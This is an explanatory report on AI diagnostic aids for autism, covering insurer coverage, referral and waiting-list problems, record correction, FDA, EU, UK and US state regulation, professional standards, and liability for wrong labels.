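Other professionals could do more of the evaluation work. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes 51 pairs of early-intervention therapists in Illinois who evaluated children for autism after about 20 hours of training. Each pair saw about 14 children over 16 weeks, for a total of roughly 700. State rules determine whether such therapists can issue a diagnosis, but even where they can't, they can do much of the interviewing and observation.

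Companies are also arranging for remote clinicians to provide confirmation. EarliPoint Health (2026), which sells the eye-tracking test, announced a partnership that combines testing in the community with a paediatrician's virtual review. Through another partnership, it offers clinics access to an outside company's licensed psychologists. A psychologist can take a good history by video, but someone still has to examine the child in person and test their hearing.

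### What insurers accept

Insurers decide separately whether to pay for a device and whether to accept a diagnosis made with its help. Several won't pay for the device. Premera's *Prescription Digital Health Diagnostic Aid for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) classes FDA-authorised autism diagnosis aids as "investigational", meaning that the insurer considers their benefit unproven. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Texas (2025) and BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Digital Health Technologies* reach similar conclusions about Canvas Dx. But Medical Device Network reports that Wyoming's Medicaid programme covers Canvas Dx, and DistilINFO reports that the insurer Highmark covers both the device and the clinician's time.

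Some insurers have reasonable doubts about Canvas Dx. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan can't tell which children should see a specialist after using it, and describes two possibilities. If only a negative label lets a child skip the specialist, 57 of the 425 children in the main trial would have done so. If a positive label does too, the number rises to 135, but 15 of those children would have had a wrong positive label with no specialist to catch it. Premera calls the Missouri results promising but wants a trial with a comparison group.

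A family whose insurer won't pay for the device may still get therapy covered if a doctor makes and documents the diagnosis properly. According to MCPAP, insurers and agencies typically want a DSM-5 checklist and the result of a named instrument, such as the Childhood Autism Rating Scale. That scale takes 20 to 30 minutes, so a doctor who has already used Canvas Dx may lose the time the device saved to a second test. Autism New Jersey's *Diagnosing Autism* lists several alternatives, including the STAT, which the Missouri doctors had replaced with Canvas Dx. Some insurers reject even well-documented diagnoses from general paediatricians, and the American Academy of Pediatrics wants them to drop this policy.

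An autonomous diagnosis would be even less likely to be accepted. Evernorth's *Neuropsychological Testing* treats computerised neuropsychological tests as unproven if no professional has to interpret them and write a report.

Insurance rules can also put pressure on the clinician who confirms the label. National Academies' *The Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration* (2025) quotes Aetna's policy that applied behaviour analysis, a common autism therapy, is unproven for children with Down syndrome unless they are also autistic. In a borderline case, a positive label could decide whether the family gets that therapy, which gives both the family and the clinician a reason not to question it.

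### Why a school may decide differently

A doctor diagnosing autism decides whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. For special education, an American school has to decide whether the child has a disability that affects their education and needs special teaching because of it. A fluent six-year-old with good grades may therefore have a sound autism diagnosis but not qualify for special education, while a child with no medical diagnosis may qualify.

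*Universal Autism Screening in Early Learning Programs* describes 13 children who screened positive for autism. Eight had new early-intervention evaluations. All eight qualified for general services, but none received an educational classification of autism. Of the five already receiving services, four received that classification.

### What Duke clinicians and parents want from an alert

Software can also raise the first concern. Researchers at Duke University are developing a tool that would search a toddler's health record and alert the doctor to possible autism. As part of that work, Emovon, Driggers-Jones and colleagues observed 17 toddler check-ups at three clinics and interviewed eight clinicians and 20 caregivers (*Understanding end-user contexts and identifying design preferences*, 2026).

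Caregivers wanted to know which information had led to the alert and what part AI had played. They wanted to hear about the alert from the clinician during the visit, when they could ask questions, and to take home a clear summary and a list of local services. Clinicians wanted a score with colour-coded levels of likelihood, each linked to a next step, and a script for explaining the system to parents. They also wanted to see the information before the visit and to track whether families later got an evaluation.

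Clinicians accepted being interrupted by an alert only if they could act on it, and they wanted to be able to postpone it. Emovon and colleagues suggest interrupting only for high-confidence predictions and leaving the rest in the record for the doctor to find.

Their example of a short explanation attributes an increased likelihood of autism to "prior developmental concerns, language delay, and screening results". A deaf toddler could have all of these. An alert that also included "no hearing test since birth" would prompt the doctor to check for hearing loss, the most obvious alternative.

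The study covered one academic health system, and it asked people what they would like, not how they behaved with a working tool.

### Where children are lost after a positive screen

The tracking that the Duke clinicians requested addresses a well-documented problem. In *Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder in toddlers*, Wallis, Guthrie and colleagues (2020) followed 2,882 toddlers with positive autism screens at a large network of clinics in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Guidelines at the time called for referrals to early intervention, a hearing test and an autism evaluation. About 26% of the children already had early intervention, and 31% got a new referral to it. Only 11% were referred for a hearing test, and 11% for an autism evaluation. Just 3.7% got every referral they should have had.

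These figures make the doctors look worse than they were. Children with moderate scores were supposed to have a follow-up interview to weed out false alarms, but clinicians skipped it for more than half of them. Of the 1,660 children who had the interview, only 100 still screened positive. About 80% of the 2,882 children had moderate scores and no interview, so many of their results were probably false alarms. But even among the 100 children whose interview confirmed the concern, clinicians referred only 48 for an autism evaluation and 40 for a hearing test at that visit.

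The clinics' software already scored the questionnaires and showed the doctor the results with a link to the follow-up interview. The children missed the steps after that, so a more accurate alert wouldn't necessarily have helped them. Families who spoke only English at home were also more likely to get a referral for early intervention or an autism evaluation than families who spoke other languages.

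A referral doesn't guarantee an evaluation either. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe a trial that offered some families a navigator to help them through the steps after a positive screen. Of the 142 children whose families were offered this help, 15 (11%) had an autism evaluation, compared with 5 of 133 (4%) without it. The help made almost no difference to how many children were evaluated for early intervention. A navigator is worth having, but nearly nine in ten children whose families were offered one still had no autism evaluation.

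A clinic that adopts a diagnosis aid should make a named person responsible for each child until the family has been seen. NICE recommends a case coordinator for every child having an autism assessment. The coordinator can take on this role once the autism team has accepted the child. Until then, the referring clinic is responsible.

### Faster labels can move the queue

Tracking referrals doesn't create more appointments. In a UK survey that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, only 17.9% of children's autism services always met NICE's recommended timelines. Referrals had risen by 115% between 2015 and 2019, while about three-quarters of services reported flat or falling funding. In another study, each child's diagnosis took an average of 11.5 hours of professional time.

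Suppose a team has 115 hours a week, enough to assess 10 children, and receives 12 referrals a week. Its waiting list grows by two children a week. If software saved 90 minutes per child, the team could assess 11.5 children a week, and the list would grow more slowly, by one child every two weeks. One extra referral a week would cancel most of that gain.

The queue can also move from diagnosis to therapy. Suppose an area diagnoses 20 autistic children a month and its therapists can take on 20 new children a month. If diagnosis aids raise the number of diagnoses to 30, after a year 120 families are waiting for therapy and a newly diagnosed child waits six months. Catalight can keep its promise to start therapy within ten working days only while it has therapists free.

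Earlier diagnosis still has some value for a family waiting for therapy, because the parents know what they are dealing with and can ask for other help. The longer waiting list may also persuade funders to pay for more therapists. But a service that reports only the time to diagnosis could show an improvement even if children start therapy no sooner. It should also report the time from first concern to first therapy session.

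### Consent, the record and contesting a label

Before a family uses Canvas Dx, the clinic should explain who will watch the home videos, how long the company will keep them and whether it will use them to improve its software. Parents should also know that they can refuse and still get an assessment. Consent is harder for a tool like Duke's, because parents may first learn of the software when it flags their child.

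NICE recommends asking for consent before seeking a report from a child's school or sharing the results with the school. The child should have a say too, when old enough. *Autism guidebook*, a guide for primary care, tells doctors to write the family a brief report and put a copy in the medical record.

The record should list the software's label, such as "Canvas Dx: positive", with the test results and separate from the diagnosis. If a clinic adds the label to the list of diagnoses before anyone has confirmed it, the next doctor may treat it as settled. When a doctor rejects a label, the reasons should appear next to it, so that nobody later finds the positive result without them.

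A family that thinks a confirmed label is wrong should first ask for the written reasons and then for a second opinion. NICE also recommends considering a second opinion when a child doesn't respond to therapy as expected. A family can reopen a negative conclusion too, because NICE tells clinicians not to rule out autism based on an earlier assessment if new information appears.

Removing a label from the record is harder. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, parents can usually ask a provider to amend their child's record. The provider generally has 60 days to respond and can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete, but the parents can then add a statement of disagreement. UK data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate information corrected, normally within a month. In both countries, a provider is more likely to add a correction than to delete the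 original entry, because the record has to show what clinicians believed when they treated the child.

By then the label may also be in the files of an insurer, a school and a therapy company. Correcting the doctor's record doesn't automatically change theirs, so the family should ask the clinic where it sent the diagnosis and have the correction sent to each recipient.

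## What regulators and professional bodies require

Clinical guidelines set out how a doctor should assess a child, but most of the law on diagnostic software governs what the manufacturer may sell and claim. A product can therefore meet every rule and still contribute to a wrong diagnosis if the clinician who confirms its label barely assesses the child.

### The American exemption for decision support

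The FDA regulates software for diagnosis as a medical device unless it falls under an exemption that Congress passed in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
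2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or in general, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

Health care professionals include psychologists, speech-language pathologists and social workers as well as doctors. A program that advises parents about their child's diagnosis doesn't qualify, even if it explains its advice clearly.

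To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the program uses, how it was developed and tested, and for which groups of patients it may work poorly. The output should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. For a toddler who says few words, it could note that the record contains no hearing test. These recommendations don't bind developers, but the four conditions are law.

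### One recommendation instead of a list

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation counted as a device, so developers had to offer a list even when only one option made sense. In January 2026, the agency said it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to name a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". A professional must still review, revise and finalise the output.

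The FDA still considers such software a device and has only chosen not to act against it, a choice it can reverse without Congress. The law firm Covington points out that the agency hasn't changed its reading of the statute and hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the software as exempt, which isn't quite right.

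That gap matters for autism because the alternatives are usually plausible. Most children in the main Canvas Dx trial had a developmental or behavioural condition other than autism. Software that identified such a child as autistic would need good grounds to set aside a language disorder, general delay or hearing loss, and a program that classifies children only as autistic or not autistic provides no such grounds. But the developer initially decides whether its product is exempt. If it decides that it is, it doesn't have to apply to the FDA, so the agency may never examine the software.

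A developer can also avoid the problem by offering a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which the FDA accepts. A hurried doctor may anchor on the first item in "autism, language disorder, hearing loss" much as they would on "autism" alone, but the list at least includes two other conditions to rule out.

Cooley notes that the FDA has also become more tolerant of risk scores. For example, the agency will leave alone a program that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. This tolerance does not extend to programs that use data with no established relevance to their recommendations, so a model that flags month-old babies from their pattern of medical care would probably remain a device.

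The FDA insists on independent review partly because of automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations, when a professional has no time to weigh other information. Cooley criticises the agency for supporting this with a single paper from 2004. That criticism is fair, but newer evidence suggests that the FDA worries too little about decisions that aren't urgent. Nobody in the ADIS experiment faced an emergency, yet the participants hardly distinguished the program's good suggestions from its bad ones.

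### Three tools under the four conditions

None of the FDA's examples concerns autism, so the table applies its reasoning by analogy.

| Condition | Tool that reads a home video | Tool that marks sentences in a record | Language model that suggests one diagnosis from notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Works on medical information | Fails | Meets | Meets |
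| Gives recommendations to a professional | Depends on the output | Meets, if it only marks | Fails, but the FDA may tolerate it |
| Professional can review the basis | Depends on what it shows | Meets, with enough disclosure | Doubtful |
| Likely result | Device | Exempt | Device, possibly without enforcement |

The FDA treats a parent's phone video as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. The tool that Li and colleagues built would therefore be a device even if it only listed events and never scored risk. Software that diagnosed a child from voice recordings would probably be one too, since the FDA's examples of devices include a program that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough. Canvas Dx doesn't analyse images, because people watch its videos and answer questions for the algorithm. But it still outputs a specific diagnosis, and the FDA has a device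 category for software that does this.

ADIS would come closest to the exemption if its developers removed the suggested diagnosis. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that match information in a patient's record to clinical guidelines, and a clinician can read each sentence ADIS underlines and disagree with it. The developers would still have to explain how well the underlining works, including how often the model misses a criterion. Restoring the count that produces the suggested diagnosis of autism would move ADIS further from the exemption, because it doesn't consider any other diagnosis.

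A language model can compare the alternatives, but the condition on independent review would be harder to meet. In an FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram remains a device because its maker doesn't disclose which information the program uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors influenced the recommendation. A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not know what data that model was trained on. The model's explanation of its answer can also be persuasive without reflecting how it reached that answer. According to Covington, the guidance doesn't address AI directly, so developers have to work out for themselves how it applies.

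Under American law, the exemption depends heavily on the kind of data software takes in, whereas the cautious view of AI in assessment is concerned with what the software outputs. A video tool therefore needs the FDA's permission even if it never names a condition, while a text tool that does name one might reach clinics without that permission.

### The special controls for autism diagnosis aids

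A product that the FDA regulates as an autism diagnosis aid has to meet "special controls", which are extra requirements for one type of medium-risk device. The agency set them when it authorised Canvas Dx in 2021 and published them in the Federal Register in December 2022, as regulation 21 CFR 882.1491. The manufacturer must provide:

- clinical tests against a reference method of diagnosis, with sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values
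- software tests, a detailed technical description of the algorithm and a cybersecurity assessment
- a usability assessment showing that the intended users can use the device safely and correctly
- labelling that explains every output, summarises the clinical tests, describes how the manufacturer chose the cut-offs and lists adverse events
- a statement that the device is "not intended for use as a stand-alone diagnostic"

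These controls also apply to later devices of the same type, such as EarliPoint, whose authorised uses have since widened.

These requirements are sensible, but they omit some of what a clinician most needs to know. The regulation sets no minimum accuracy. The four performance measures it lists do not include the share of children who receive a label, although Canvas Dx's clearance summary reports it. The regulation also does not require separate results for girls, ethnic groups or speakers of different languages.

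The stand-alone statement mainly restricts the manufacturer, which couldn't lawfully market its device as a replacement for a clinician's evaluation. But the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise, so a doctor who copies "positive for autism" into a child's record without further thought breaks no device rule. In its 2022 order, the agency relied on labelling and the usability assessment to address the risk that clinicians would misinterpret a result. Neither requires the company to show that clinicians reject wrong labels.

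### After the software changes

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The exception is a change the FDA has approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Canvas Dx received such a plan in April 2025.

The plan allows Cognoa to adjust the thresholds, retrain the model and add questions. The device must stay within its authorised use, and retraining may not change the model's basic architecture. New questions may cover only behaviour that a parent, analyst or doctor can observe or report through the existing questionnaires. Cognoa must test each change under an agreed protocol. If Cognoa departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new clearance.

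This is a reasonable way to let software improve, but a doctor's experience with one version may not apply to the next. By Cognoa's figures for the first 254 prescriptions, moving the thresholds to label 81% of the children would have raised the share of wrong labels from about 6% to about 13%. The plan's stated aim is to label more children while keeping the predictive values at least as high, so it shouldn't allow that change. But the doctor sees only "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate", and these results look the same after a change.

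The special controls give the doctor some protection by requiring the labelling to summarise the device's performance and explain its cut-offs. The FDA's general guidance on change plans also recommends that manufacturers update the labelling after each change, describe current performance and say how they will inform users. But the public summary of the Canvas Dx clearance doesn't mention notifying individual clinicians, and few paediatricians will reread a manual to look for a new threshold.

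Before the first result from a new version, the doctor should receive a short notice of what changed, what share of children now get a label and how many of those labels are wrong. The notice should also state whether Cognoa measured this on new children or recalculated it from old data, since a retrained model can look more accurate on old data than it is. Each result should carry a version number so that, if a girl's result changes from "indeterminate" in March to "positive" in June, her doctor can check whether the software changed or the girl did.

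### What the FDA may do about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, doesn't change any rules. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on the subject in the 2027 fiscal year.

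Under the FDA's discussion paper, risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA would look at the substance of an output, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't make it less directive. By the same logic, "positive for autism" followed by a reminder to use clinical judgement is still a diagnosis.

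One testing method in the paper, shadow deployment, would suit autism software particularly well. The software produces results for real patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the output. In a study like the one in Missouri, doctors would reach their own diagnoses first, so their agreement with the software would be independent evidence of its accuracy.

A more worrying idea is to accept greater uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including repeated benchmark tests and clinician review of a sample of cases. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, strongly favours this trade-off because it would save companies money before launch and could catch problems that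 no earlier study would find. For autism, later monitoring is weaker than it sounds because no laboratory result would reveal a wrong label, so a company could collect thousands of outputs without learning which were errors. To find the errors, clinicians would have to reassess a sample of the children without seeing the label.

### The European Union's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The company must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it must enable the people who oversee it to:

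- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

For an autism diagnosis aid, this should mean that a clinician knows which children the company excluded from its trials, can see how close a score was to the cut-off, and can reject a label as easily as accept it. The law doesn't give these examples, and technical standards will have to supply much of the detail.

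The Act requires only one overseer for a diagnosis. It requires two competent people to check a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, and it allows exceptions.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the company must enable awareness of automation bias, although much of the bias comes from workload, training and other conditions that the clinic controls. Under Article 26, the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but it has no equivalent duty to make them aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that companies will treat their own duty as a requirement to display a notice. They argue that the law should be read as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely, and they want technical standards to draw on current research.

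In a Pakistani experiment on diagnosis, a 20-hour course didn't stop planted errors from misleading physicians, so a sentence about automation bias on a login screen is unlikely to do better.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of overcorrection. A company that wants to show it takes automation bias seriously could display so many warnings that clinicians reject correct labels too, and some autistic children would then wait longer for a diagnosis.

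### Which European date applies

Article 14 doesn't yet bind the makers of diagnostic devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as some decisions in education.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess it before sale. European device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis. Autism diagnosis aids would therefore almost certainly be high-risk, and a tool that only marks evidence for a diagnosis might be too. Only some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside this category.

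Both dates could apply to software used with the same child. A hospital's diagnosis aid would have until August 2028 to comply, while a school system that used AI to decide what level of education the child should receive would probably fall under the education rules from December 2027.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on sale before its compliance deadline has to comply only if its maker substantially modifies it later. A medical device launched in early 2028 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years if its design stayed much the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those used by public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

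Article 14 in its present form may never apply to diagnosis aids. Manufacturers wanted device law alone to govern their products, but the final Omnibus allowed this only for machinery. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls that outcome unfortunate. The Commission can now limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further by exempting medical devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically reapplied them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

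The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI-generated autism label that a clinic almost always accepts, though none seems to have done so. The clinic would then have a legal reason to show that its doctors sometimes disagree with the AI.

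### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Diagnostic software falls under medical device regulations from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The regulations predate modern AI and leave some software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer certifies its own product.

The MHRA set up a National Commission to advise the government on replacing this framework. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were sufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

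The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026), they include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the staged approach to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. For example, a diagnosis aid might start in a few specialist autism teams, where experts would notice its mistakes, and move to other clinics only if it performed well. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted to know when clinicians use AI and wanted it to support clinicians, not replace them. The Commission is advisory, so its recommendations are not binding until the government acts on them.

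British data protection law is more specific about human review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. When such a decision is significant and uses health data, the organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent or a basis in law. A doctor who clicks "confirm" on every label might not count as meaningfully involved, but the Act doesn't set a minimum level of review, such as examining the child or reading the notes.

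### State laws in the United States

American states license health professionals, so they can regulate the clinician directly. Texas comes closest to addressing whether a clinician must confirm an AI diagnosis. Under a 2025 law, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence and review the records the AI creates. They must also tell the patient that they are using AI. The law doesn't require a separate examination of the child.

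Illinois and Nevada are stricter about mental health care. A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or detecting emotions or mental states in therapy services, and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that AI writes. The law includes diagnosis in those services but excludes physicians from its definition of a licensed professional. A psychologist and a paediatrician in the same Chicago clinic might therefore face different rules for the same video tool. It is unclear how far the law applies to autism assessment, which many people wouldn't call therapy.

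Nevada limits mental and behavioural health providers mostly to administrative uses of AI and requires them to check its output for accuracy. The state also forbids public schools from using AI to do the pupil mental health work of a school psychologist, counsellor or social worker. A program that summarised a child's file for a Nevada school psychologist might be lawful, but one that replaced the psychologist's judgement wouldn't be.

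In California, health providers that send patients clinical information written by generative AI must include a disclaimer, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption encourages review, but a quick read may be enough to qualify.

### What professional bodies expect

Professional bodies expect more of individual clinicians than most of these laws require. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows automated scoring and interpretation, but psychologists must choose such services based on evidence of validity and are responsible for how they use the results. With limited exceptions, they may give an opinion about a person only after an examination adequate to support it. A psychologist who signs an autism diagnosis based on a software report alone would struggle to meet that standard. The association's 2025 guidance on AI adds that psychologists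 should be open with patients about using AI and shouldn't let it replace their own judgement.

For paediatricians, the clearest rules come from ordinary autism guidance. The American Academy of Pediatrics' requirements, as MCPAP adapts them, don't allow a diagnosis to rely on any single tool, so they exclude one based only on Canvas Dx whether or not they mention AI.

The National Association of School Psychologists expects its members to choose accurate and valid scoring programs and to judge for themselves whether a computer's findings fit the child. Federal special education law also bars schools from using any single measure as the sole criterion for deciding that a child has a disability, so even a perfectly accurate label could not determine eligibility on its own.

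Behaviour analysts provide much of the therapy for autistic children and often spend many hours with a child soon after the diagnosis, but they usually can't diagnose autism under their own licence. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board's ethics code requires them to work within their competence and to make sure, as far as they can, that someone assesses medical needs that may be influencing a child's behaviour. An analyst who notices that a boy responds only when he can see the speaker should ask for a hearing test, even if his file contains a confirmed label.

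### A real review or a named person

A useful way to compare these rules is to imagine a clinician who reads "positive for autism", glances at the summary and signs.

| Rule | Who has to act | Would the quick signature satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption for decision support | Developer | Yes, if the clinician could have checked the basis |
| FDA special controls | Manufacturer | Yes |
| AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Manufacturer and clinic | Possibly, if the clinician is competent and able to override the label |
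| UK law on automated decisions | Clinic | Probably not, though the minimum is unclear |
| Texas law on AI in diagnosis | Clinician | Possibly, if reading the summary counts as review |
| Psychologists' ethics code | Psychologist | No |
| NICE and American Academy of Pediatrics guidance | Clinician | No |

The product rules ensure that a qualified person can review the label, but only the clinical and ethical standards clearly call for that person to examine the child and consider other explanations. Compliance with these standards is also the hardest to check from outside, because licensing boards and professional bodies usually investigate after a complaint, and a family that never learns a label was wrong has no reason to complain.

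Regulators could use records to find clinicians who approve a device's labels without properly reviewing them. In the main Canvas Dx trial, 81% of the device's positive labels were right. At that rate, the chance that 20 positive labels in a row are all right is about 1.5% (0.81 to the power of 20). A clinician who has accepted 20 in a row has therefore almost certainly accepted a wrong one, unless their patients are much more likely to be autistic than the children in the trial. This wouldn't prove carelessness, since a careful clinician can also miss an error, but it would be a good reason to have a second clinician reassess some of the children. None of the rules in the table requires a clinic to count how often its clinicians reject a label.

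## Who answers for a wrong label

Most of the rules on diagnostic aids apply before anyone labels a child. When a label turns out to be wrong, the family may want an explanation, action against the doctor, or compensation, and each comes from a different source.

### Blame, discipline and compensation

Moral responsibility falls on whoever could and should have acted differently. A doctor who signs a label without reading the notes is to blame even if the label is right. A manager who hides that a device does badly with bilingual children is also to blame.

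Professional discipline exists mainly to protect future patients. The General Medical Council in Britain, or a state medical board in the United States, can warn, restrict or suspend a doctor whose work falls below its standards, even without finding that a child came to harm. But these bodies can't compensate the family, and they have no power over a software company.

Legal liability is mostly about compensation, so it requires harm. A doctor who signs 50 labels unread may face discipline but no lawsuit if all 50 are right. A company may have to compensate a family even though nobody there was to blame. The software can't be held liable because it isn't a legal person.

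Who answers for a wrong label depends on the details of the case. In one invented example, Ana is three, speaks little and rarely points. Her paediatrician writes "possible autism" after the first visit, but an AI diagnostic device returns "negative for autism", and the paediatrician tells her parents not to worry. A specialist diagnoses autism when she is five, after two years without support.

Sam is also three and has a language disorder. The device returns "positive for autism", and his paediatrician agrees without arranging a language assessment. Sam spends 18 months in therapy designed for autistic children before a speech therapist notices that he gestures, plays pretend and shares jokes like other children.

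### Negligence: was the doctor reasonable?

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a doctor can give a child the wrong label without being negligent. The family generally has to prove that the doctor owed the child a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury that the law recognises.

In English courts, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what they did, as long as that opinion stands up to logic. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains this test, which comes from the cases *Bolam* (1957) and *Bolitho* (1997). In the United States, a jury usually decides after hearing experts from both sides. German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed experts.

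Berz argues that a doctor who follows wrong advice from a tool endorsed by NICE or a similar body will usually count as having acted reasonably. This protection is weaker if the doctor ignores the tool's stated limits or other evidence about the patient. It would not help either paediatrician here much, because clinical guidelines rule out relying on one tool. Ana's doctor dropped a suspicion without investigating it, and Sam's doctor never checked the most obvious alternative.

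Now change Ana's case so that the device returns a correct positive label and the doctor overrides it. In Berz's view, software that beats the average doctor doesn't automatically create a duty to obey it, since it may not beat this doctor with this patient. Such a duty could arise only if:

- regulators have approved the tool
- a body such as NICE has endorsed it
- it suits the patient
- the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it gave its result

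Even then, the doctor could depart from the advice for a good reason. The child's eye contact with the doctor would be a poor reason, because some autistic children make eye contact. This is an argument about how English courts should decide the question, which they haven't settled.

Proving harm may be harder than proving carelessness. Ana's parents would have to show that earlier support would probably have left her better off. In a 2005 cancer case, *Gregg v Scott*, the House of Lords refused compensation to a man whose chance of a cure had dropped from 42% to 25% after a late diagnosis, because a cure was unlikely from the start. If an expert gave Ana a 40% chance of doing much better with earlier therapy, she might get nothing in England for losing that chance. Many American states compensate people for a lost chance.

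*Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000) is also an encouraging precedent for families. A council's educational psychologist had tested an 11-year-old girl and missed her dyslexia. The House of Lords held the council liable and accepted that a missed developmental diagnosis can cause a recognised injury if the child achieves less as a result. The case didn't involve AI, but the reasoning would fit Ana's case well.

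### Product liability: was the device defective?

Under strict product liability, the family has to prove that the product was defective, that the child suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

A wrong label doesn't prove that a device is defective. About one in five of EarliPoint's labels was wrong in its trials, and the company disclosed this. If a device errs at its published rate, a court could decide that it is as safe as people were entitled to expect. Ana's family would have a better claim if the company had changed a cut-off and missed more autistic children as a result, or if a fault in the app had scrambled her mother's answers.

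If a doctor overrides a correct label, the product worked, so the family's claim is normally against the doctor. An exception might be a case where the product's display was so confusing that the doctor misread the result.

In the United States, a company that adequately warns the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient. The statement that a device is "not intended for use as a stand-alone diagnostic" therefore protects its manufacturer as well as the child. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

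Britain may bring software and AI under strict product liability. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed this in October 2026. The Commission's final report is due in late 2027, and the government would then have to legislate. For now, OECD's *UK Doctors and NHS Face Legal Risks Over AI Errors in Healthcare* (2026) warns that clinicians may be left responsible for AI mistakes.

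### The EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. This software includes apps designed to diagnose specific diseases, according to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*.

The 1985 directive still governs older products, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that substantially modifying one after the deadline can bring it under the new rules. A company that retrains an old model in 2027 may therefore lose the benefit of the earlier law. National parliaments have been slow to pass the new rules into law. By June, only Hungary had adopted its legislation, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

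The rules on evidence help families most. Ana's parents can't inspect the algorithm, but if they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must presume the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

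The AI Act's oversight rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028, and breaking them might then trigger the presumption too. If so, a company that gave doctors no practical way to reject a label would find it hard to defend itself.

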